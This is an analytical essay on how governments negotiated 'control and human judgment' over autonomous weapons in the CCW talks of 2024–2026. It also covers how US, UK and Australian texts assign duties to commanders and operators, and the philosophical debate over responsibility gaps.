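As a phrase, "meaningful human control" is as vague as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", as skeptics complain. Even *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a recent philosophical paper that supports the concept and builds on the tracking and tracing conditions, describes it as still relatively vague and contested in law.

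In 2016, Article 36 wrote that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would all, like "meaningful", leave open what control is required, and that states should spend their time specifying it. It preferred "meaningful" partly because "appropriate" suggests that the answer changes with each context. If states did specify the control they require, those specific limits would determine their obligations, and the choice of adjective would matter little.

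How well this reply works depends on the limit. When the ICRC published its position, one expert told Defense One (2021) to expect arguments over what counts as an "unpredictable" weapon, and the word does need a definition. The ICRC's limits on duration and area give no figures in minutes or square kilometers, and "effective" supervision is no more precise than "appropriate" judgment. A government could therefore accept the treaty and change little on these points.

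The two provisions that the ICRC wanted to add in August 2026 are much more definite. Investigators who recovered a drone and found human shapes among its target profiles would have found a violation, without needing to know what its operator was thinking. A list of objects that are military by nature would include tanks and exclude buses, though some cases would be doubtful, such as a truck that both armies and builders use. Engineers could also apply both provisions at the design stage, which supports the ICRC's (2026) claim that new rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

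## The wording on human control negotiated in Geneva

From 2024 to 2026, the GGE tried to write down what people must control when a force uses an autonomous weapon. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised during the talks. By November 2024, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the draft treated human control and judgment as essential. Delegations still disagreed about when people must exercise control and whether they must control the weapon itself, its effects or only the decision to use it.

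Suppose a commander sends a drone to search an empty valley for rocket launchers for two hours, and refugees start walking through the valley after an hour. If people must control the weapon, somebody has to be able to redirect the drone or call it back. If they only have to control the decision, the commander did so at launch by judging carefully based on what was known then. If they must control the effects, the commander needs a way to keep the drone's strikes within what he or she judged lawful. Either a recall link or a much shorter search might be enough.

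In den Bosch asked governments in 2025 whether people could exercise judgment and control "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the weapon selects and engages a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament program that monitors the talks.

### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of December 18, 2025, contained a general requirement and a list of ways to meet it. The group wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It listed five measures through which States "should" secure this, and the list is not exhaustive. It is useful to sort the measures by what people would control and when, though the group did not do so.

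| Measure | What people would control | When |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | The decision | Mainly before the attack |
| Effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The effects | Before launch, by setting the limits |
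| No significant change by the system to its own mission parameters without human intervention | The weapon | During the mission |
| Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | The weapon | During the mission, or in advance if the mechanism is automatic |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects" | The effects | Before launch |

The draft required more than a careful decision to launch, but a force could meet all five conditions without any contact with the weapon afterwards. In the example of the valley, the commander would assess the law beforehand, confine the drone to one stretch of ground and one type of target, lock its settings and set it to self-destruct when its time ran out. The condition on effects would be the hardest to meet. If refugees were likely to use the valley, a commander could hardly claim to have adequately anticipated what a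 two-hour search would do. A separate paragraph prohibited using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires.

The measures were less definite than they look, in part because they set no maximum area or duration. The ICRC cites the last measure as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the December wording was only "military objects", which could arguably include a bus carrying soldiers.

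The group used firmer verbs in the section on accountability. States "must" ensure that individuals are accountable, partly by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". They must also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have violated IHL and to act on the findings. But they only "should" provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. This division is odd, since an untrained operator using an interface they could not understand would have a good excuse if investigated.

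### "Control and human judgment"

The December phrase was already a compromise. Belgium's delegate later recalled that many governments, including his own, had started from "meaningful human control". By the summer of 2026 the chair's draft had dropped "context-appropriate" and referred only to "human judgment and control", with a sentence saying that this did not imply constant direct human control. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties, and the group needed every party taking part to agree.

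On September 1, the second day of the final session, In den Bosch proposed reordering the phrase to read "control and human judgment". He said some delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech recognition. In return, he offered a second sentence, under which human beings would exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that it would comply with IHL. He called the two sentences a package.

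"Human" naturally applies to both nouns in the old phrase but only to judgment in the new one, so a machine could exercise the control. The US delegate welcomed this change, saying that weapons had contained "automated measures of control" for decades and that these carried out human judgments about what the law requires.

Israel supported the change for a related reason. According to the UN transcript of that afternoon's meeting, its delegate said the old phrase could suggest "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it, without anyone supervising it afterward. The UK delegate argued that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls a state may need, because states also govern their weapons over their whole life cycle. In the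 UK's view, humans must make the legal judgment, and measures of control put that judgment into effect.

Pakistan's delegate objected that people take every measure of control, including limiting the area, choosing the target profile and keeping the ability to switch the weapon off. He warned that if the text attached "human" only to "judgment", readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. In a statement to the same session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch also asked that "human" be linked to both "judgment" and "control". Norway, Belgium, Bulgaria, Greece and Panama preferred the old word order too, though several were willing to give it up if the rest of the package was strong enough.

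A remark by Finland's delegate, who accepted the change, shows that Pakistan's concern was realistic. She said that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could still abort it. This would be a valuable safeguard, but if a government counted it as the control the text requires, people's role could shrink to a judgment made before launch.

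Canada gave probably the clearest account of how judgment relates to control. Its delegation understands judgment as a person's decision about what is necessary to keep an attack's effects lawful, and control as the steps that follow from that decision. People may take those steps directly or indirectly, before or during the attack. Canada preferred the original order but would accept the new one if the second sentence stayed, because that sentence made people responsible for deciding how much control was necessary.

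The order of the words matters less if the second sentence is meant to identify who exercises control. Greece accepted the reversed order for that reason. Much of the debate therefore shifted to the condition in that sentence and to how long a person's judgment remains sound.

### Control over effects, and for how long

The ICRC tried to separate control over a weapon system from control over its effects, which delegations kept conflating. Its representative said that IHL requires humans "to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack", but does not necessarily require direct human control over the system itself. She said this requirement follows from existing rules, under which the users of any weapon must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what it does. Switzerland, Ireland and France had made similar points that morning.

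Ordinary artillery illustrates the difference between controlling a weapon in flight and controlling its effects. Gunners cannot steer an unguided shell or call it back, but they control its effects by choosing the target, the type of shell and the moment to fire, and the flight is short enough that little can change before it lands. An autonomous missile defense on an empty sea works much like this. The ICRC's position therefore answers the objection that a rule on human control would outlaw weapons that armies have long used lawfully.

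Requiring control over a weapon's effects is less of a concession than it may seem, because it can require some control over the weapon itself. When a weapon operates for hours in a place where people move about, limits set at launch may not keep its effects lawful. The only remedy may be to let somebody intervene or to make the mission much shorter. The ICRC accepted that the details would vary but insisted that all the listed measures apply to every autonomous weapon. Australia, Canada, Israel and Turkey held that the measures were examples from which a state could choose.

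Delegations on both sides objected to the chair's condition, "provided they determine". Israel wanted to delete it because it might require a human determination for each use of a weapon, which in Israel's view IHL does not require. The US delegate agreed that commanders must make judgments in good faith, but thought they could not always make a specific finding of legality in practice. Pakistan's delegate thought the condition was too weak, because a commander who determined in good faith that an attack would be lawful would have satisfied the paragraph, "whatever capacity" there was to restrain the weapon afterward.

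Norway's delegate shared this concern and referred to the duty of constant care for civilians in Additional Protocol I, which can require a fresh assessment as circumstances change. Ireland had proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment for as long as the weapon is operating. Singapore's delegate replied that this implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. He gave the example of air defense, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene usefully. Norway answered that the proposal required only that, if the law calls for a new judgment during the attack, people must be able to apply its result to the weapon at that point.

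On Norway's reading, Singapore's example is not a problem, because an air defense engagement that lasts seconds leaves no time for a new judgment. The two-hour search of the valley does leave time, but when the refugees arrive, a commander without a link has a legal reason to reconsider and no way to act on it. Sri Lanka went further and called "indirect" control a legal loophole, since it could allow attacks with no real-time supervision. A rule against indirect control would probably exclude the missile defenses that most other delegations wanted to protect.

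The US delegation moved some way toward Norway's position. It acknowledged Ireland's worry about long gaps between a person's judgment and the weapon's effects, and proposed a measure to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" where feasible. The remaining difference was over what to do when this is not feasible. Under the American approach, a commander without a working link has done everything feasible and may continue, while under Pakistan's, the lack of a link may be a reason not to launch. A careful commander may still have no means of stopping the drone, and Pakistan's delegate separated the two ideas by calling care "a standard of conduct" and capacity an ability to act.

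Governments that wanted the strongest noun did not always want the strongest limits. China called human control the core of the paragraph, but found limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation too restrictive and asked to keep only the reference to types of targets. The United States resisted the term "human control", yet complained that the draft asked only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, when the law requires them to do it. It considered three measures always necessary:

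- use within a responsible chain of command;
- an assessment of the expected effects, including harm to civilians;
- steps to limit that harm.

### The report of September 4

The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of September 4, 2026. UNODA lists it as the final report, after drafts of July 7 and September 3. According to the United Nations, when In den Bosch presented the report the following week, he said that it required control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the "international law applicable in armed conflict". The report also specified how people exercise them and listed relevant measures. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. The final report therefore kept the new word order, at least part of the second sentence, and a description of the law that the United States had taken from the CCW's preamble.

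The record shows that the group removed several provisions, though exactly what it removed is harder to establish. By July the draft no longer included the measure confining weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, which the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots regretted. On September 1 the chair suggested deleting the limit on the number of engagements because the draft already mentioned the "scale" of an operation. Norway thought this was a mistake, arguing that requiring a new authorization after a certain number of attacks is a very practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intent.

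On September 3, In den Bosch removed a paragraph whose December version said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" could weaken states' existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the decision.

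The rule against a weapon changing its own mission parameters apparently disappeared even later. Delegations had disagreed over whether to tighten or loosen it. Belgium wanted a person operating the system to approve such changes, because under the draft the approval could have come from an employee of the manufacturer. Turkey wanted weapons to be able to adapt when an enemy disrupts their communications, and the United States saw legal and practical problems. On the last afternoon, Turkey's delegate still referred to a provision on mission parameters. A week later, France listed limits on changes to these parameters among the elements missing from the report, along with legal reviews of modified systems and the practical side of accountability.

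This supports Austria's complaint. Its delegate told the same meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs, and that "a few delegations", which he did not name, had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, to a three-year-old text "at last minute". Panama also regretted the lack of guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice. But Austria joined the consensus and called the elements a solid basis. Switzerland, which had lost points it considered central, described the result as a starting point.

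The group also had to settle when a person's choice of target takes a weapon outside the text. Israel argued that once people have determined a specific target, they have made the critical judgment. Brazil feared that governments would use such an exclusion for weapons whose operators knew nothing about the circumstances of the eventual attack. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded an understanding on September 4 that a weapon used against a group of targets is excluded only if the personnel themselves determined the group, such as a particular formation. If they only specify a class of targets and the weapon selects among them, the text still applies. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between a specific formation of tanks and any tank of a certain model.

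Turkey's delegate then stated her government's interpretation for the record. Besides limiting the force of "must", she said that "control and human judgment" created no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct human control in every phase. She added that weapons could act by themselves, including to navigate and protect themselves, within parameters a human had authorized earlier, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

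Turkey's statement does not change what the other governments agreed, but its reading is compatible with most of what is known of the report, which suggests that the report adds little to the law. The report's value is mainly diplomatic. In 2019 the group could not agree on what human control meant or whether the term was useful. Seven years later the United States, Russia and China accepted that using these weapons lawfully requires control as well as human judgment, but they did not settle whether the control must remain available after launch.

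### The resolution and the Review Conference

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC, in a statement quoted by Anews, described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. That is more states than belong to the CCW, but the resolution was a recommendation and could not bind the CCW.

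The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva for five days and closed in the early hours of November 21. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays Associated Press reporting. The Swiss broadcaster RTS reported that most governments wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the RTS report.

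The choice of verb makes little difference to the experts' daily work, since they will be drafting an instrument either way, but it affects what governments have promised. A mandate to negotiate a binding protocol would have settled the instrument's legal status in advance. Under the mandate for 2027 and 2028, the experts will recommend whether it should be binding, and a government can join in all the drafting and still refuse at the end. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

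The experts can also reopen the wording, because they recommended their September elements without prejudice to later discussions. Norway and Pakistan can ask again for a capacity to intervene, and Israel can ask again to leave the matter to measures taken before use. The US delegation suggested in September that a new mandate would need more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Austria warned that another round of deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes.

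Governments that want a treaty could try to negotiate one in another forum, where no single state could block it. But South Africa, which supports binding negotiations, cautioned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW, and India, Russia and South Korea also wanted them to stay there. Moving the talks would probably get supporters a stricter text on human control, but they would have to write it without some of the countries most likely to build and use the weapons.

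## Which duties fall on commanders, operators and others

Each armed force has to turn "control and human judgment" into duties for particular people, whatever the talks in Geneva produce. The US Department of Defense does this for weapons in Directive 3000.09, and the UK Ministry of Defence does it for nearly all military AI, including decision support, in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). Neither document lists each role's duties in one place.

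Other sources fill some of the gaps. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction for developers that took effect on September 8, 2026. REAIM's A Coruña text makes recommendations on records and investigations. In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West (2024), a Canadian law professor who spent ten years as an army officer, works out what commanders should do under the Political Declaration.

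The table combines these texts. "Not assigned" means that none of them gives the duty to that role, though other military rules may.

| Role | Must know | Must decide | Must record | Must be able to stop | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior official | The risks that remain after safeguards | Whether to approve development and use | Evidence for decisions on risk; a yearly assurance statement in the UK | A project, by refusing approval | Directive 3000.09; JSP 936 |
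| Developer and tester | How the system performs and fails in realistic conditions | How to design and test it | Known errors and weaknesses; AI models and data used in writing the code | AI-written changes to safety-critical code, until a person approves them | Directive 3000.09; JSP 936; Pentagon software instruction |
| Legal adviser | All the law that applies to the system | Whether the system is consistent with that law | The legal review | Not assigned, but US officials cannot complete a senior review without the legal review | Directive 3000.09; JSP 936 |
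| Commander | The system's limits, the target and its surroundings | Whether, where and how to use the system | Not assigned | Uses that go beyond what officials approved | Directive 3000.09; West's recommendations |
| Operator | What the system is doing, and which actions are left to the operator | Whether to attack, where the system leaves that choice | Not assigned | System functions, by a clear procedure | Directive 3000.09 |
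| Investigator | What the system and the people using it did | Whether anyone broke the law or the rules of engagement | Incidents and lessons learned | Not assigned | REAIM's and West's recommendations |

None of these texts requires commanders or operators to record why they made a particular attack. An investigator could therefore learn which program labelled a clinic as a weapons store, and what the program's known weaknesses were, without learning whether the officer who approved the strike had opened the file on the target.

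The duty to withdraw a faulty system is also unassigned, because JSP 936 requires the withdrawal but does not name the person who must order it. An operator who notices the fault may assume that a senior officer will act, even though that officer has not heard about it.

### Officials, developers and lawyers

Each major organization in the British defense ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. The officer is probably most useful when a system passes from its developers to its users. The sending officer must ensure that the receiving organization has arrangements for accountability, and the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk. If they do this well, the programmers' knowledge of a weapon's faults is more likely to reach the commander who will use it.

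Every major organization in the UK Ministry of Defence has now appointed such an officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025), a summary of the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The ministry planned to describe the officers' duties more fully in the unpublished second part of JSP 936. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that another ministry handbook outlines the senior roles.

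American military developers are responsible for their code even if an AI program wrote it. Under an instruction that MeriTalk describes, they must treat such code as unverified and review it about as rigorously as code that people wrote.

Responsibility for monitoring a system after delivery is less clear. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still settle the question. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that need senior review to have a monitoring regime before troops receive them.

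Lawyers advise on systems and review weapons, but neither the American nor the British document gives them a veto. They may also have little time. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints a Pentagon release on counter-drone weapons. Under it, a legal review should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information. Ten days may be enough for a radio jammer that another service's lawyers have already reviewed, since the services must share their reviews, but it seems short for a new weapon that uses AI to pick its targets.

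The same policy requires officials to document their reasons when they deny a request to use a counter-drone system. The release doesn't mention a similar requirement for approvals, so denying a request may involve more paperwork than approving it.

### What "appropriate care" means

Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to do so with "appropriate care". The Political Declaration extends this requirement to the development, deployment and use of all military AI. Neither text defines the phrase, and West points out that it is not a term in the law of armed conflict or in international criminal law. She wrote her paper to help Canada, which was leading the declaration's working group on accountability with Portugal.

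In West's interpretation, commanders and operators exercise appropriate care when they make a conscious decision about using a system in the case at hand. They must base it on what the system does, how they have trained with it, what they know about the target and its surroundings, and what the law requires. Care therefore depends on knowledge as well as effort. Before relying on AI to make targeting decisions, West thinks, a commander needs to know:

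- how many people and objects in the area have a doubtful status;
- how well the system tells fighters from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones;
- how often its data is updated, and how it weighs new information against old;
- how strongly it leans toward holding fire when a target is ambiguous;
- whether it can spare lawful targets that the rules of engagement protect, such as a school that fighters are using.

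She considers the last two helpful for the mission, though the rule of distinction may not strictly require them. The age of the data may matter most for an officer with a ranked list of forty buildings. A program that is excellent at recognizing weapons stores could still recommend a building that became a clinic last week.

West also proposes that commanders must not rely on a system if, in that situation, it is worse than their own people at distinguishing targets or weighing civilian harm against military advantage. If it is better, West argues, the duty to take precautions can require them to use it where feasible. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the commander needs error rates for both the staff and the program, measured in similar conditions. Testers can run a program on thousands of old images, but it takes much more work to find out how often a tired team of analysts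 is wrong at night in a city they have just started to watch.

West's interpretation does not bind the governments that endorsed the declaration, but it gives them a standard to train and test people against, which the phrase alone does not.

### What commanders and operators each need

The commander's duties mostly concern the whole attack, beginning with the choice of system. Directive 3000.09 requires combatant commanders, who head the largest US commands, such as Central Command, to use a weapon in line with its design, testing, operator training and approval. A more junior officer who directs an attack comes under the general duty of care. Both need to know, for example, that officials approved a munition for attacking radars in open country and not for searching a city. Both also need the authority to choose another weapon or none. If headquarters has ordered them to use that munition,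 headquarters is responsible for that choice.

The commander then sets limits on area, time and types of target, and needs recent information about where civilians are and how they move to do so. The commander is also responsible for judging proportionality, because an operator may never have seen the wider plan. This requires enough time to question the estimate of civilian harm, and the authority to delay the attack while somebody checks it.

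Commanders must also supervise the people who use the system. If an operator approves every recommendation within a few seconds, the commander should find out whether the system is very good or the operator has stopped checking. West notes that the law already requires commanders to investigate and punish violations by their subordinates.

She is less consistent about commanders' duties after launch. In her discussion of distinction, she treats a strike as lawful if the target was lawful at launch, given the information available then. Later she endorses the legal scholar Peter Margulies's idea of "dynamic diligence", which requires a unit to monitor its autonomous weapons continuously and be able to shut them down at any time. The first standard suits a rifle shot, but the second is a much better guide for a drone that spends two hours searching for a target. However, the second standard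 demands more than Directive 3000.09 does and would rule out any weapon that works without a data link.

Operators have narrower duties. They check the particular target, watch for signs that the system is failing, and stop it or refuse to go on when something is wrong. The directive helps them watch for failures by requiring the interface to give feedback on the system's status and make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will.

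An operator deciding whether a building really holds weapons needs to see the images or reports behind the recommendation, and preferably a source that the program did not use. Status displays don't help with that decision. The operator also needs time to look at the evidence. Spending ninety seconds on each of forty buildings would take an hour.

Besides a stop button, operators need permission to use it without asking first and some assurance that they won't be punished for a false alarm. Stopping also carries risk, because an operator who halts a strike on a real launcher may leave it free to fire on friendly troops. A commander can reduce the pressure on operators by deciding in advance who may stop an attack when in doubt and who may restart it. Operators must also refuse clearly unlawful orders. West counts this as part of military discipline, along with intervening when a colleague's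 use of a weapon may lead to a war crime.

The US military services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment with a weapon, but for commanders they only have to provide and review training and doctrine so that commanders understand the weapon. A commander who sets the weapon's limits may therefore have no certified training on it. REAIM's text recommends that people in the chain of command also receive training, with a period of familiarization before a system goes into operational use.

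### Five procedures proposed in Australia

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army website, opens with a scene in an operations room, where an ally's AI model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian commander has never met the ally's intelligence staff, who spent sixteen hours building the evidence. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. The article criticizes Australia's defense AI policy of March 2026 for setting out principles but no working standard for such a decision.

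It offers five procedures for units to adapt and try out:

- **Call and response:** The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about its data. The commander acknowledges each item before authorizing the strike.
- **Bias flag:** Staff tag a recommendation if an ally supplied the training data, if nobody knows where the data came from, or if the model has changed recently. The flag does not stop the strike, but it changes what staff must document and can trigger a review afterward.
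- **Second reviewer:** Another officer must also approve strikes above a set threshold, such as a certain probability of civilian harm.
- **Legal script:** The legal officer runs through five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not depend on the AI.
- **Review record:** After the strike, the unit records the model, its confidence, the checks that people made and any warning about the data.

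These are one writer's proposals, not Australian doctrine, and the article gives no trial results. The review record is probably the most valuable of them, because it would fill the gap in the American and British rules on recording particular attacks. It would also let a headquarters notice when a model keeps making the same mistake.

Reading the confidence score aloud could mislead people. A score of 0.94 is only useful if the model is right about 94 percent of the time when it gives that score, in conditions like those of the attack. Even then, the model would be wrong about two or three of every forty buildings with that score. The score may also measure how closely a building resembles known weapons stores, which does not determine whether attacking it would be lawful.

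The second reviewer helps most when looking at different evidence, because two officers who read the same screen are likely to make the same mistake. Time is also a problem, since answering five legal questions in thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each. The article would let units set a maximum delay for the second reviewer, but a commander who can't extend the ninety seconds may have to choose between following the procedures properly and making the strike.

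### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organization that built or bought it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples were civilian accidents, including the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, so they do not show how often this happens in armed forces.

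An officer who has ninety seconds to approve a strike is an obvious person to blame if the building turns out to be a clinic, because the approval carries the officer's name. But other people chose the program and its settings, and decided how fast the staff had to work. A rule that requires a human in the loop could therefore protect those people and leave the officer with the blame.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement of the Pentagon's position that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This rightly includes the officers who set the pace of operations, but it leaves out the officials who buy an AI tool and the engineers who test it.

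The usual answer is that duties should match real authority. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 supports this, stating that an AI system's behavior is "not solely the responsibility of the operator". Those who govern a project must identify who is responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data.

This reply shouldn't excuse careless operators. An officer who had twenty minutes and a file of recent photographs, but didn't check the clock or the file, deserves much of the blame. The reply could also be abused, since an armed force could make duties match authority by asking less of its operators instead of giving them more time. That would make the blame fairer but leave civilians worse off.

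Before a system enters service, a military should ask whether each person has the information, time and authority that their duty requires. If an officer has ninety seconds to check a building and cannot do it in that time, the military can allow more time or have someone else check earlier. If it does neither, whoever set the limit should answer for the missing check. That would be a fair way to assign responsibility within the military, whether or not a court could convict anyone.

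### Acting on an ally's recommendation

In a coalition, the person with the duty to judge may have no right to see how the tool produced its recommendation. In the article on The Cove, the commander interrupts the ninety seconds to ask the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" According to the article, an Australian commander always answers to Australian law, but in practice Australians who deploy with allies work to whatever standard the ally has built into the tool.

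The allies' policies use similar language, so the difficulty is more often practical. An ally may have set the program to require less certainty about a target, or may have different rules of engagement for buildings such as schools, but the commander sees the same score either way.

Under British rules, when the UK uses AI that another country developed, the Responsible AI Senior Officer or a delegate "must" be satisfied that it meets British policy, and there must be a statement of ethical assurance. When the UK shares its own AI with a partner, the officer only "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy. The weaker wording is understandable because the UK cannot supervise another country's army.

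JSP 936 is less clear about a partner that keeps its program and sends only the result. It notes that allies may share AI outputs, but the duty to check applies when the UK makes "use of non-UK developed AI and/or related data". A list of forty buildings sent by radio might count as related data or as ordinary intelligence. If it counts as intelligence, the British commander could act on the output of a program that no British official has assessed.

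Allies can settle much of this before an operation. They could agree that every recommendation must include the name of the model, the age of its data and what people have already verified. An ally may be unwilling to reveal how its program works, but these facts disclose much less than the software would. They would also help the commander answer some of the questions on West's list.

If even that much is missing, the commander can treat the recommendation as a lead and confirm the target with national sensors. This will often be impossible in ninety seconds, and the commander can then decline to act on the recommendation, as the article notes. But refusing also carries a risk, because the target may be a launcher about to fire on the ally's troops. National leaders should therefore decide before the deployment how much unverified AI output their commanders may act on, so that commanders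 do not have to set that limit alone during an operation.

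## Whether anyone can be held to account when an attack goes wrong

Even if an army gives every officer a clear duty, courts may be unable to convict anyone after an attack kills civilians. West thinks autonomous weapons make little difference to this, and that the existing rules on commanders and states work at least as well for them as for other weapons. Her opponents argue that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap.

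There is a moral gap in responsibility if nobody deserves blame for a wrongful death, and a legal gap if no rule lets a court or other authority impose consequences for it. A commander who recklessly endangers civilians deserves blame but may lack the intent that a war crime requires, while a government may owe compensation for deaths that nobody could have prevented.

### The argument for a gap

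Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument mostly about civilian machines, and usually treated moral and legal responsibility together. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator is responsible if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
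3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules. It learns partly by trial and error, so it will make mistakes that neither its maker nor its operator could predict.
4. Neither of them has enough control to be responsible for those mistakes.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so some harms will have no one responsible for them.

One of his examples is an elevator that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting.

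The third step is much weaker for a weapon whose software stays fixed after testing. Matthias also dismisses statistics too quickly. He argues that knowing how often elevators perform well does not help to assign responsibility when one fails. But people are responsible for the risks they take as well as the results they choose, and a commander who knows that a weapon picks the wrong target in three attacks out of a hundred has important information for deciding whether to use it.

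The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he thinks, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their families never learn who killed them and why. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He then considers whom to blame:

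- **The programmers** may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns for itself, the less its choices are theirs, much as parents stop being responsible for their grown children.
- **The commander** would be responsible for an artillery shell that landed in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and blaming the commander becomes less fair the more the machine really chooses.
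- **The machine** cannot be a proper object of punishment unless it can suffer. If it could suffer as people do, sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

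Comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers weakens the claim that nobody can be held responsible for what the weapons do. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) points out that nobody has trouble blaming Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it, or to give a decision to a machine that lacks the competence to make it.

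Sparrow's argument also depends on a machine that acts on something like its own beliefs and desires. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were more like artillery, and so is a present-day drone that mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher. His moral argument therefore applies poorly to present weapons. A legal gap doesn't require such a machine, because it can arise whenever nobody involved had the state of mind that the crime requires.

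### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's gap but accept another one. Suppose engineers build a bridge to withstand any flood it is reasonable to plan for, and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it. People die, but nobody is to blame, because making the bridge stronger would have been a poor use of money. Simpson and Müller call the reliability one can reasonably demand of a system its tolerance level, and argue that weapons have one too. It could be permissible to use a weapon that attacked, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants.

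They require that the weapon expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. The number of attacks therefore matters as well as the error rate. If drones made half as many mistakes per attack but an army attacked three times as often, the risk to civilians would rise by half.

So even these defenders of autonomous weapons accept that some innocent people would die without anyone being to blame. They think this is tolerable because more would die otherwise. This is a strong reply if the comparison is accurate, but checking it requires good figures on how often human crews make the same mistakes. Schulzke argues instead, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, that the military chain of command settles who is responsible. The chain can show who made each decision, but if everyone decided reasonably, there is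 still no one to blame.

### What a criminal court must prove

The Rome Statute is the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 25 makes people liable if they commit a crime alone, jointly or through another person, or if they order it. It also covers people who assist a crime, but generally only if their purpose is to make the crime easier to commit.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. To intend a result, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Off (2023) explains in *Translating Intent and the Concept of Desire in International Criminal Law* that the law often treats people as intending a result they know is certain, even if they don't want it. An officer who blows up a bus to destroy a radio on board, knowing that the passengers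 will die, intends their deaths in this sense.

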